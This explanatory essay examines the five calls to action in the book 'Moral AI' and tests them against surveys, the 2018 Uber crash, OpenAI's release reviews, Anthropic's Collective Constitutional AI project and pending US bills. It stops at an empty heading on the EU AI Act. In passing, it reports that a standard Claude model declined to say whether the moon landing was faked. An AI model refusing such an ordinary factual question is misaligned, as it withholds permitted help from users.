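# What the book "Moral AI" recommends: its five closing calls to action and whether they can work

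## The book and the problem its last chapter addresses

*Moral AI: And How We Get There* is a book for general readers about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Pelican, an imprint of Penguin, published it in February 2024. Two of its three authors work at Duke University: Jana Schaich Borg, a neuroscientist and data scientist, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher with a chair in practical ethics. The third, Vincent Conitzer, is a computer scientist who directs a laboratory on cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon University and has a second post at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. *Moral AI* argues that people can build and use AI safely and ethically, but only if they think carefully about the values they want to put into it.

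In Chapter 1 the authors explain what AI is and where it falls short of human intelligence. Chapters 2 to 5 cover safety, privacy, fairness and responsibility. Chapter 6 is about whether AI can incorporate human morality, and its main example is the authors' research on which patient should receive a donated kidney when several need one.

*Sztuczna Inteligencja*, Damian Szczęch's (2025) Polish review of the book, describes how the kidney project works. The researchers first surveyed as large and varied a group as possible, using open-ended questions about which features of a patient ought to matter. A second group then chose who should get the transplant, and the team used those choices to build a statistical model of how much weight people give each feature. The researchers say they used only methods that let a person see how much each feature contributed to a decision. Since ignorance about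 transplants can distort people's choices, they also propose to test what respondents know, fill the gaps and ask again. They call the result "artificial improved democracy".

A model of this kind is a technical tool, meaning software or a method that addresses one ethical problem in an AI system. A test for bias in a hiring program is another. In her lecture slides, *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, Schaich Borg describes plans to extend the kidney work to other scarce medical resources and to job applications. She also warns her audience that technical tools are "not sufficient on their own" and refers them to the book for what else has to happen.

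### The five calls to action

Those other things are the subject of Chapter 7, "What Can We Do?", which starts on page 189 and is the last numbered chapter. The authors begin it with a mismatch between the many published principles for moral AI and the AI that companies actually build. Schaich Borg's own name for this is the publication-to-practice gap: the distance between what ethicists and researchers publish, tools included, and what AI makers do. The authors respond with five calls to action. In substance, as Szczęch summarises them, they are these:

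1. Spread the technical tools for building moral AI, so that many more teams use them.
2. Share what organisations have learned about putting moral AI into practice.
3. Train people in the ethics of AI.
4. Bring users into the discussion.
5. Put public policy on moral AI in place.

The authors use "moral AI" to mean AI that people build and use through deliberate decisions about its morally significant effects. They defend this idea at the end of the chapter by arguing that nobody can build AI without assumptions about right and wrong, because whatever a system does has effects that matter morally. A developer who never thinks about ethics therefore still makes such assumptions, but without examining them.

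In the short Conclusion that follows, the authors concede that nobody can foresee all the harm AI will do, and that human moral judgement is unreliable, especially about a technology that develops fast and earns its makers a lot of money. They still expect research, regulation and education to influence how AI turns out. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes the book's last sentence: "AI is just along for the ride—for now."

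### Why published ethics rarely changes products

Szczęch reports six causes of the gap. He lists them separately from the five calls, so matching calls to causes requires interpretation, and some of the matches are loose.

Ethical principles are not law, so a company can endorse them and then ignore them. *Machine learning for precision medicine* (2026) reports that researchers who assessed whether AI ethics codes work "came up empty-handed", and that the United States has since rolled back recent policy mandates for responsible AI. Many codes are also too vague to follow. *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare* (2024) cites a review of major guidelines in which 75% offered only high-level principles with very little detail, and over 80% gave little or no practical guidance. The fifth call, for public policy, directly addresses the lack of legal obligation. It does less about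 the vagueness, because a law that only tells engineers to be fair gives them no more practical guidance than a vague code does.

AI makers also face moral decisions they haven't been trained to make. In a 2024 essay for company leaders, *Moral AI and How Organisational Leaders Can Get There*, Schaich Borg gives the example of employees who must decide on their own what kind of fairness to aim for. This is hard because more than 20 measures of fairness exist and some of them conflict.

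For example, suppose a court uses software to predict which defendants will reoffend before trial, a use of AI that the authors discuss in Chapter 4. Out of 100 defendants in group A, 50 would reoffend; out of 100 in group B, 20 would. The software catches 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group are reoffenders. By those two measures, it treats the groups alike. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%. Defendants who would not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged if they are in group A. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the software makes mistakes, no adjustment can make all three measures equal. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and that is a moral decision even if the engineer sees it only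 as a setting in a program.

Some developers say they have had little preparation for ethical problems. In the focus groups for *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026), one participant said that, without training, "sometimes I don't even know what the problems are". Another started to think seriously about ethics only when journal reviewers raised it about a manuscript. These are only a few people in one field, but medicine has a long history of ethical review, so developers elsewhere may well have had less exposure to ethics. The book's third call to action addresses this lack of preparation directly by recommending training in "moral systems thinking", the skill of seeing how a product, its makers, its users and their institutions together produce moral effects.

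The third cause concerns the technical tools. A bias test measures something about a data set or a model's output, but it doesn't fix poor communication between the people who make AI and the people who use it, so a team can pass the test and still release something that its users find unfair. Schaich Borg's essay gives an example from early 2024, when the image generator in Google's Gemini chatbot depicted historical people with the wrong racial identities. Google had an elite legal compliance team and had created many of the available fairness tools. Schaich Borg presumes that its developers had over-corrected for some other bias. She puts the cost to Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than $70 billion, which presumably means lost stock-market value. The episode is good evidence that tools and lawyers were not enough, but weaker evidence that poor communication was the cause, because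 a rushed release or too little testing could have led to the same errors.

The fourth call, to involve users, fits this cause best. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) lists research outputs that do not match practitioners' needs among the known obstacles. The first call depends on solving this problem, because a tool that does not suit a team's work will not spread far, even if its inventors share it freely.

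Deadlines and budgets are another obstacle. Companies want a product that makes money soon, and ethics comes second. The most specific evidence is a 2023 study of technology companies by Ali and colleagues, which *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* summarises. They found three main barriers: product launches override everything else, ethics is difficult to quantify, and companies reorganise their teams so often that knowledge gets lost. *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of RAI* (RAI is "responsible AI") draws on academic experts and a workshop, and lists economic constraints first among five obstacles. Schaich Borg likewise reports that employees say "time and time again" that financial goals take precedence, even where leaders say they care about ethics.

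Some of the pressure comes from outside the company. Ethics Unwrapped points to passages where *Moral AI* explains that AI development will almost certainly continue at great speed because scientists enjoy the discoveries, managers and shareholders want the profits, and the United States and China each fear losing a race to the other. The second call, for shared good practice, can help a manager who wants to fit ethical review into a tight schedule but does not know how. It gives a manager who would rather skip the review no reason to spend money on it. Public policy could provide that reason, since a rule that covers every competitor removes the advantage of skipping the work.

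The same preference for new revenue persists after release. An AI life cycle runs from the first idea through design, training and release to later changes and withdrawal. The authors complain that, after release, teams develop the product further when they could be correcting its ethical faults. The reorganisations that Ali and colleagues describe probably make matters worse. If a fault is found a year after launch, the people who inherit it may never have known why their predecessors designed the system as they did. Two of the calls are relevant to this problem. Shared practice could include routines for repair after release, and users can often notice a fault before the makers do.

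The sixth cause is the lack of a generally accepted measure of moral impact. A company can track its sales from week to week but has no comparable figure for a product's moral effects, so it cannot easily set a target, reward a team for meeting it or tell whether last year's changes helped. Researchers have produced many measures of fairness, for example, but do not agree on which to use. None of the five calls, as Szczęch gives them, is about measurement. The first two come closest, because better tools and pooled experience might in time produce a common standard. Until one exists, nobody can show that following the calls, for example with a training course or a new tool, has made AI more ethical.

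### Schaich Borg's earlier papers

Schaich Borg had worked on this diagnosis for some years before the book came out. In *Four investment areas for ethical AI* (2021), she described mounting evidence that principles and technical tools have little impact on the AI people create in practice. She called on society to invest in four areas, and insisted that it address them together because each depends on the others. She expected the work to take iteration and compromise among several disciplines.

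Other researchers were making similar lists at the time. Gupta (2021), in *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI*, summarises a paper by Daniel Schiff and colleagues that gives six reasons why corporations fail to act on AI principles: misaligned incentives, the complexity of AI's impacts, the divide between disciplines, how organisations distribute responsibility, the governance of knowledge, and the difficulty of identifying best practices. This list overlaps considerably with the one in *Moral AI*, especially on incentives. Poor communication with users and the neglect of faults after release are more distinctive of the book.

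In *The AI Field Needs Translational Ethical AI Research*, Schaich Borg (2022) addresses her fellow researchers rather than society at large. She divides the response to calls for ethical AI into two waves, the first of principles and the second of technical tools, and finds that both have had only a limited effect on the daily practices of people who make and use AI. She compares this to medicine and ecology, where researchers documented similar gaps between their discoveries and what people used. Those fields put large resources into new subfields to gather evidence on how a laboratory result becomes a solution that people adopt. She proposes that AI do the same with translational ethical AI, which would study how practitioners can use published ethics tools in real products. In her view, the research community has a moral duty to fund it.

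The philosopher David Danks made the same comparison with medicine in slides from April 2022, a few months before her paper appeared. He thought each branch of AI ethics had done basic research on a single component and missed the rest: people who wrote principles ignored practice, and those who designed ethical algorithms ignored the surrounding technology.

The analogy with medicine is imperfect because doctors have a professional duty to their patients, which regulators and licensing bodies enforce. A product manager at an AI company usually has neither the duty nor the oversight, so even solid evidence that an ethics tool works might not persuade anyone to adopt it. Translational research can show companies how to put ethics into practice, but several of the six causes stem from the lack of any requirement to do so.

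Progress since 2022 looks slow even in healthcare, where the methods for such research already exist. *From Algorithm to Policy* (2026), a survey of the literature on AI in healthcare from 2016 to 2026, found that implementation science, the study of how organisations take up new methods, remains under-represented in that literature. The field's established frameworks are common in work on other healthcare innovations but rare in work on AI. This finding is inferred from the papers' dominant themes and keywords, so it is more reliable evidence of what researchers write about than of what hospitals do.

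There is also disagreement about what kind of gap this is. *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles to practice gap* (2024) argues that putting ethical principles into practice always involves shared reflection, including by people with first-hand knowledge of the subject, and that the institutions around AI developers should provide the infrastructure for it. On this view, researchers cannot finish the ethics and then deliver it to engineers, because part of what a principle means becomes clear only when a team tries to apply it to a particular product. The third and fourth calls, for training and for discussion with users, fit this view. The first call is harder to reconcile with it, at least if spreading tools means giving teams a finished product and expecting it to supply the ethics.

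## What the book asks of technologists and companies

The first three calls are directed at people who build AI and the companies that employ them. Researchers and engineers would do most of the work of spreading technical tools. Managers would have to share what they have learned about good practice, since they decide how a company runs its projects. Nearly everyone, from data scientists to executives, would receive training.

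### Call one: spread the technical tools

In practice, the first call requires researchers to make their tools usable in ordinary product work, and companies to give engineers time to use them. If it succeeded, teams would test models for bias as routinely as they test software for bugs. Large companies already give such tools away, so price is not the main obstacle. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* (2025) mentions IBM's AI Fairness 360, which helps engineers find bias in data sets, and a toolbox for examining models and data that Microsoft shares on the developer platform GitHub.

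A tool can work in a paper and still be of little use to a product team. Suppose researchers invent a method that makes a lending model equally accurate for men and women. They test it on a public data set that records each applicant's sex, using their own model and a definition of fairness they chose. A bank that wants to use the method may not record its customers' sex. It may buy its credit scores from another firm and be unable to change them, and its lawyers may prefer a different definition of fairness.

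Ruster, who reviews the literature on why responsible AI practices fail, describes a related problem. Many tools are designed as if a few people controlled the whole system, when in fact many teams each build a part and hardly anyone understands how the parts work together. In a study by Widder and Nafus that Ruster cites, developers readily acknowledged harms but thought somebody else should deal with them.

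In *From Awareness to Action* (2026), Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab surveyed people at Dutch institutions who apply machine learning to public health about fairness. They based the questionnaire on interviews with four experts and collected 73 valid responses between February and August 2025. Nearly three-quarters of respondents knew that frameworks for fairness existed, but only 10 of the 73 (14%) used fairness metrics to assess bias, while 52% relied at least partly on informal discussion. Most (84%) would accept a small or moderate loss of accuracy for fairness.

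The sample is small, and respondents described their own behaviour, which people tend to present favourably. Only one respondent worked in the private sector, so the results may not hold for companies. Still, the results suggest that people can know about tools, and even approve of their purpose, without using them.

Even a bias test that everyone uses can miss bias. Suppose a hospital wants to find the patients who most need extra care, so it trains a model to predict what each patient's care will cost. Two patients are equally ill, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other $6,000, because the second has poor insurance and sees a doctor less often. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the second patient as less in need. A test that compares predicted costs with actual costs will find nothing wrong, because the hospital's mistake was using cost to measure need.

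Cases like this support Schaich Borg's warning, in slides she wrote after the book, that tools alone are not enough. In her essay for company leaders, she nevertheless expects researchers to produce many useful tools, though she admits that these need more work before they are usable and effective enough. Ruster quotes a 2021 paper in which Morley and colleagues found little evidence that tools of this kind made algorithmic systems easier to govern.

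### Call two: share practices that work

The second call is for companies to share how they have put moral AI into practice, so that a manager who wants to do better does not have to start from nothing. Ethics Unwrapped lists two problems discussed in Chapter 7: how to get companies to adopt codes of ethics and take them seriously, and how to overcome the habit of "fail fast and fail often" at many AI start-ups.

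Companies have long adopted codes and done little with them. Ruster describes a study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran of the 1994 Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. Most of these firms had taken cheap steps such as writing an ethics policy, but they differed greatly in how far they put the policy into practice. The researchers concluded that an ethics programme depends on support from the rest of the organisation. Thirty years later, Bughin studied large global firms and found that few had put responsible AI into practice extensively.

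Schaich Borg's essay suggests three steps a company could add to its code. The company should first survey employees anonymously about what stops them from acting on its ethical goals. It should then give staff at every level a way to flag concerns about a product, and tell them how it dealt with each one. Finally, it should hold ethical reviews throughout a project, from the first proposal onward.

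The early reviews are a response to the start-up motto "fail fast", which means releasing a rough version quickly and learning from whatever goes wrong. This is sensible when failure hurts the company, as when a confusing button loses it a few sales, but much less so for hiring software, which can wrongly reject applicants who may never find out. Developers can also put off dealing with ethics. Ruster cites research by Vakkuri and colleagues on start-up developers who had ethical concerns but did not act on them because they were only building a prototype. Prototypes influence the final product, so a fault left in the first version may be expensive to remove later. A review at the proposal stage costs less because there is nothing yet to rebuild.

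Schaich Borg wants these reviews to fit "agile" development, in which teams work in short cycles and revise often. Teams could still try ideas quickly and fail in private, as long as they found the ethical problems before their customers did.

She also proposes "Moral AI KPIs". A KPI, or key performance indicator, is a figure that a company uses to judge a product or an employee, such as monthly sales. Leaders would develop the moral KPIs with product and engineering managers, then use them alongside existing KPIs to decide whether a product had succeeded and who got a raise or a promotion. Leaders' own pay would also depend on them. She reasons that employees will not believe a company cares about ethics while it rewards them only for financial results.

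This is one of her most concrete proposals, and it could change behaviour quickly, but there is no accepted measure of moral impact. A company can easily count a team's completed ethical reviews, but a team can complete a review without changing anything. Counting the concerns employees raise would be worse, because a manager could improve the figure by discouraging people from speaking up. A better indicator might be the share of confirmed faults that a team fixes within three months, although even this would reward fixing the easy ones first.

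Ruster reports evidence that badly designed incentives do harm. Rakova and colleagues interviewed people who work on responsible AI in industry and found that misleading metrics led companies to make poor trade-offs. Much of the ethical work was voluntary and went unrecognised, which supports Schaich Borg's case for rewarding it. But some companies that tried to correct their incentives made them so rigid that staff lost motivation. Moral KPIs therefore probably work best as one input to a manager's judgement, at least until companies have more experience with them.

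Even an anonymous channel for raising concerns works only if somebody with authority acts on the reports. Widder and colleagues, whom Ruster also cites, found that software engineers could identify a wide range of ethical problems without any checklist but lacked the power to fix them. Some kept quiet because they could not afford to lose their jobs, feared that other employers would blacklist them or needed to keep a work visa. Anonymity helps with these fears.

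In the Dutch survey, too, people who noticed a problem often did nothing about it. Altamirano and colleagues found that 72% of respondents did little or nothing to reduce bias, and 81% did little or no monitoring of fairness. Asked what they do with findings of bias, only 8 of 72 chose immediate correction. The researchers recommend that teams write their definition of fairness into the design requirements and link every report of bias to a specific correction. Companies could share practices like these under the second call. It is more doubtful that they will also share their failures, since an account of what went wrong could help a competitor or a lawyer.

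### Call three: train people in moral systems thinking

In its third call to action, *Moral AI* recommends that engineers, data scientists, user-experience designers, product managers, marketers and executives all learn moral systems thinking, because a product's moral effects often come from several people's decisions together. For example, an engineer might improve a video app's recommendations, a designer might make the next video start automatically, and a marketer might advertise the app to teenagers. Each decision seems harmless, but together they may keep fourteen-year-olds awake until two in the morning. Someone who has learned moral systems thinking would ask about the combined effect before release and would know which colleagues to involve.

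Ethics Unwrapped quotes the authors as saying that this training should draw on behavioural ethics, the study of how people actually make moral decisions. Well-meaning people often act badly under pressure or fail to notice that a decision has a moral side, and a course that only explained principles would do little about that. A course based on behavioural ethics might have team members practise objecting to a launch date when everyone else in the room wants to go ahead.

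In her essay, Schaich Borg explains in more detail how to do this. She compares moral systems thinking to other skills that people learn through practice, feedback and failure, and says that isolated online modules will rarely be enough. She says training should let employees make mistakes without affecting consumers. She would begin with product managers and engineering managers, who decide how daily work is done. She also suggests that companies pay for technical staff to study ethics at graduate level, and for compliance staff and social scientists to study the engineering.

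Her slides describe a research project that might help, a "moral GPS" that her team is still developing. A person would train an AI model on moral judgements they made while calm and rested, and correct its mistakes. The model would later flag decisions that did not fit those judgements. This could help a manager notice when a deadline was distorting their judgement. It would be less useful for learning to think about systems, because a person can be consistent and still overlook how a product affects strangers.

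Training of any kind seems to be rare. In the survey by Altamirano and colleagues, 51% of respondents said their organisation had no training programme on fairness, and only 3% had regular training. No respondent named internal training as a way they kept up with the subject.

The benefit of more training is harder to judge. Students who take a course in technology ethics may show more awareness of possible harms than other students, but people who already care about ethics are more likely to choose such a course. Lack of awareness may also not be the main problem in every workplace. The engineers Widder and colleagues studied could already see the problems, whereas some of the medical AI developers discussed earlier said they could not. If engineers often see problems they have no power to fix, a company will probably gain more from training the managers who can fix them. This makes Schaich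 Borg's advice to start with managers more persuasive than a general plan to train everyone.

Some of the necessary knowledge already exists outside AI. Teachers, doctors and social scientists developed their professional standards partly in response to past mistakes. A company that builds grading software could treat itself as working in education and accept that profession's standards from the start. If it treats itself only as an AI company, it may adopt just the standards it can turn into statistical checks and ignore the rest, such as a teacher's freedom to overrule a grade. Training in moral systems thinking would be more useful if it taught people to look for such standards.

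### Can ethics be implemented?

In *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles to practice gap*, Christian Herzog and Sabrina Blank criticise calls to close this gap for instrumental reasons, such as faster adoption of AI or greater public trust. They also criticise two common ways of closing it, by giving engineers ethical rules they can simply follow or by buying guidance from ethics "experts". In their view, both can turn ethics into another form of technical implementation, where the team carries out a new specification and nobody has to think about whether the product is a good idea.

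Parts of Schaich Borg's essay are open to this objection. She begins with a crisis of trust, citing polls in which only 15% to 35% of Americans trusted AI companies to act responsibly. She also cites a 2022 survey in which 36% of organisations had already faced legal challenges or lost revenue, customers or employees because of AI bias. These are good reasons for a company to pay attention, but a company that could win back trust through advertising would have less reason to change its products. Moral KPIs are open to the objection too, since a target can easily become one more specification to meet.

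The third call is the best reply. Schaich Borg wants employees to learn moral systems thinking, which means working through ethical problems themselves, amid uncertainty and with colleagues whose moral views differ from their own. It is not a set of rules, and a company cannot hand it over to a consultant. She also tells leaders that nobody knows how to solve every ethical problem that AI raises, so engineers have no finished answer to implement. Her approach is close to the shared reflection that Herzog and Blank recommend.

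It does not fully answer their objection, because a training course for employees provides neither the outside participants nor the supporting institutions they also want.

Ruster reaches a related conclusion by sorting barriers and remedies according to which part of a system they concern. The categories run from a model's settings, through processes, to the rules and incentives around them and finally to people's purposes. Ruster identifies four barriers to responsible AI:

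- the belief that technology is neutral, so that its makers are not responsible for how others use it
- lack of power to act on a concern
- the division of work among so many people that nobody feels responsible for the whole
- an organisational culture that does not value responsibility

Together, these barriers involve all four parts of the system, but technical remedies address only settings and processes. This suggests that the first call cannot succeed without the other two. Training could weaken the belief in neutrality and help people see beyond their own part of the work. Better incentives could give people more power and gradually change the culture. Ruster's conclusions come from a review of existing research, so they are better evidence of where remedies are missing than of which ones would work.

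### The calls applied to the 2018 Uber crash

In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road where crossing was illegal. "Moral AI" discusses the case in Chapter 5 as a puzzle about responsibility. As Szczęch summarises it, the woman in the driver's seat had not watched the road for several seconds before the crash, though she might not have had time to react anyway. The designers had not considered that people might cross where they were not supposed to, and had made several other mistakes. Uber had low safety standards and had ignored earlier problems. The authors also consider whether the pedestrian, the state government or the AI itself was responsible, but they do not settle the question. The book does not ​supply the application of the three calls to the crash that follows.

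Following the first call might have exposed the design error. A shared collection of simulated road situations is a technical tool, and if it had included people crossing outside crosswalks, the car's failure could have shown up in simulation. But such a collection contains only the situations somebody thought to include. If Uber's engineers had written their own, they would probably have left out those pedestrians too.

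The second call is most relevant to the earlier problems that Uber ignored. Under Schaich Borg's proposals, employees could have flagged each problem, and the company would have had to tell them what it had done about it. If managers' pay had depended partly on fixing such faults, they would have earned less by ignoring them. Uber might also have learned from other companies' shared practices that its standards were low, though none of these measures would have forced it to raise them.

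Training in moral systems thinking would have directed attention to the whole arrangement, in which Uber relied on a person to correct the car's mistakes. A team with this training should have asked whether somebody with little to do for hours can stay alert, and whether even an alert person would have time to brake. Either question could have led to a slower car, better warnings or a different test route. These questions are easy to think of after a death, though, and a trained team might still have missed them or lost the argument with its managers.

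Of the three, the second call probably had the best chance of preventing the crash, because Uber already had warnings and nobody needed to foresee anything new. The book's point about responsibility helps explain why a company might ignore such warnings. When it is unclear who will have to answer for a failure, nobody has a strong incentive to prevent it.

### OpenAI's release reviews

Some AI companies now have reviews that a team cannot skip. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023, for example, required the company to test its most capable models for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. It allowed release only if the company rated the remaining risk medium or lower. Researchers have also proposed that AI companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

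A required review goes further than a code of ethics, because a team that ignores a code can still launch its product. Testing before release also gives the company a chance to find mistakes before they reach consumers, much as Schaich Borg recommends, though she would start when somebody first proposes a project. If a model gained access to the internet during training, for example, a review just before release would come too late to prevent it. A review at the proposal stage could lead the team to train the model without a live internet connection.

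The reviews are also narrower than what the book asks for. They cover the dangers of very capable models, so a model could pass them and still treat some groups of users unfairly. OpenAI wrote the rule itself and can relax it, which is one reason the authors also want public policy.

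## What the book asks of the public and policymakers

A company that follows the first three calls still judges its own work. The last two involve outsiders, as users discuss a system with its makers and governments make rules for it.

### Call four: involve users and affected people

AI makers have to act first on the fourth call, civic participation, because they decide whether anyone outside the company hears about a product before launch. Szczęch words the call as an instruction to enter into discussion with users. Read literally, that leaves out many of the people with the most at stake. The users of a hiring program are employers, and the applicants the program rejects may never see it. Civic participation therefore needs to include the people a system affects as well as those who use it.

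Public input could change different decisions at each stage of the AI life cycle. In his 2022 slides, Danks lists ethical questions for the whole cycle, from identifying a problem to refining a finished system. Suppose a city wants software that picks out benefit claims for fraud checks. Danks would first ask what problem the city is trying to solve, and whether a solution would create problems for others. Claimants might reply that most wrong payments come from a confusing form, and the city could then rewrite the form instead of building software. During design, they could help decide how many honest people the city may investigate in order to catch one fraud. Before release, they could argue that the software should only alert a caseworker and never stop a payment by itself. Later on, Danks asks which errors the makers should fix and whose needs they did not meet, and claimants whose payments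 were delayed can answer that better than engineers can.

People can influence an AI system most in its early stages, which tend to get the least attention. The World Economic Forum (2022) complained that discussions of AI ethics often cover only development and deployment, although many problems arise earlier, in conception, research and design. Once a company has a working product to show people, they can still get its settings changed but have little chance of changing its purpose.

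Civic participation differs from market research, which also puts questions to ordinary people. Market research aims to find out what customers will buy or put up with, and the company owes the respondents nothing. Civic participation asks what a system ought to do, and it includes people who will never be customers. For example, a video app's market researchers may find that teenagers love it when the next video starts automatically. Parents and teachers might object, but a survey of users would not reach them.

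### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to let members of the public write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, the "constitution", and a grader model picks which of two answers to a prompt fits a principle better. Training then steers the new model towards the kind of answers the grader picks. Anthropic's staff had written the existing constitution themselves. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, its blog post about the project, the company acknowledges that this gave developers an "outsized role" in selecting Claude's values.

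*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited participants for the project. A survey company found 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, but its records did not allow the researchers to do the same for race. They accepted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in pilots without this filter had been confused and had submitted off-topic statements.

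The researchers assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure is weak support, because many people have heard of ChatGPT but never discussed it with anyone. The participants were probably more interested in AI than most Americans, and so less like people who encounter it only when a bank or employer uses it on them.

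Participants used Polis, an online platform for group deliberation, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. The organisers started the list with 21 examples of useful statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. After 30 votes, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals that this kind of training could not carry out, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

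A statement needed more than a simple majority to get into the public constitution. Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities so that a large group could not outvote a small one. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. With 95% and 60%, it scores only 0.57, even though most people in both groups agree with it.

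Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This set the cut-off at a score of about 0.72 and excluded more than half of the 275 statements. They matched the number mainly to keep the training from going wrong, not for reasons of democratic theory.

About half the concepts in the public constitution matched Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The researchers left out the two statements behind the hardest disagreement because the two groups could not agree on either. Under one, the AI would put the common good above individual rights, and under the other, it would put individual liberty above collective welfare. Choosing only statements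 with broad agreement produces rules that few people mind, but it leaves out the disputes for which people most need a fair procedure.

To see what difference the rules made, the researchers trained two small models that were identical except for their constitutions. They scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model, 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, especially disability, which may reflect the public's rules on accessibility. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists agree that it was real, while the standard model declined to answer.

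Human raters who compared the models noticed little difference. On harmlessness, the standard model scored 22 Elo points and the public model 0, a gap that Huang and colleagues call only just statistically significant. A gap of that size normally means the higher-scoring model wins about 53 comparisons in 100. Anthropic had reported no significant difference in its earlier post.

The researchers had no direct way to measure whether the public model followed the public's principles, so none of these tests did. The experiment is good evidence that a thousand members of the public can write workable rules without making a model noticeably less capable, but weaker evidence that the model followed those rules.

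The public model was an experiment and never became a product, but in its March 2024 technical description of Claude 3, Anthropic reported adding a principle on disability rights from this research. The much longer constitution of January 2026 had a different kind of outside input. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers for their feedback. Willison (2026) counted fifteen external contributors in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. Reviewers like these can catch subtle mistakes that a vote would miss, but fifteen people are not a cross-section of the public. It is not yet settled which outside actors may help shape the document, a question raised in Lawfare.

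### Participation for show

A company can consult the public, announce that it has listened and change nothing. An article in Stuff (2026) calls this "participation-washing". It says organisers typically bring the public in late, ask narrow questions and give people no power over the outcome, while a company or agency controls the agenda, the data and the decision. The article argues that if the organiser can overrule the public's input, the process is only consultation, however democratic it looks.

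Citizens' juries and assemblies bring together a cross-section of the population to discuss one issue and make recommendations. The Data Justice Lab (2022) reported that organisers in the UK and elsewhere increasingly used them for questions about data and AI, but it found few opportunities for citizens to participate meaningfully in decisions about facial recognition.

Collective Constitutional AI did well on openness. Anthropic published the votes, examples of rejected statements and a list of its own doubtful judgement calls, so outsiders can check how a statement became a rule. The project did less to share power with the public, since Anthropic chose the question and could ignore the answer.

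Still, a ban on overruling the public would go too far. A thousand people can vote for something dangerous or impossible, and somebody has to be able to refuse. A company could meet most of the objection with a few commitments. Before consulting anyone, it would say which decision was still open and promise to follow the result or publish its reasons for not doing so. An independent body would choose the participants, moderate the discussion, and report a year later on what had changed.

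Someone outside the company would also need the power to block decisions that could do serious harm. A piece in Stuff points out that drug companies cannot decide alone that a drug is safe to sell, because a regulator weighs the evidence and can refuse. Few companies will hand over such a power voluntarily, so the fourth call depends partly on the fifth.

### Call five: put public policy in place

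The fifth call is for legislators and regulators, because AI makers have no legal duty to follow ethical principles.

Schaich Borg, speaking for herself in an undated interview with the careers site herCAREER, calls it naive to think that regulation will resolve AI's ethical problems, since it will always be too slow and never sufficient. But she sees "no chance" without it, and expects things to go "off the rails" if companies don't feel that anyone will regulate and monitor them. Monitoring matters as much as the rule, because a manager under deadline pressure has little reason to obey a rule that nobody checks.

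*Moral AI* is less clear about what kind of policy it recommends, at least as the reviews describe it. Szczęch reports the call in a single line, without naming a regulator or a penalty, and Ethics Unwrapped does not describe it. Neither review mentions a way to keep rules up to date, although Schaich Borg's complaint about slowness is a good reason to want rules that a regulator can revise quickly.

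Andrew Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers, who would be accountable for real-world results. Verifiers could update their tests without waiting for a legislature. But if AI companies could choose their own verifier, competition might reward the most lenient one.

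### The proposals in the US Congress

Congress has been slow, as Schaich Borg would predict. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three major proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. None of the three is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

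The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, a Republican and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and that version required independent audits and transparency reports from large developers. Trahan's revised version contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

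Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards, even before a company's own staff could use them. Regulators could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would remove some of the uncertainty about responsibility that the book's authors found in the Uber case. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, though the government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

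Any of the three laws would meet the central demand of the fifth call by turning some voluntary commitments into legal duties. They would do much less about the everyday systems that the middle chapters of *Moral AI* cover. Software that scores defendants for a court and typical hiring programs are not frontier models, so they could keep producing unfair results without breaking any of these laws. The provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe also don't give users or affected people a say.

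The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, without waiting for Congress. The MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law, which would make it harder for a later president to undo.

### The EU AI Act

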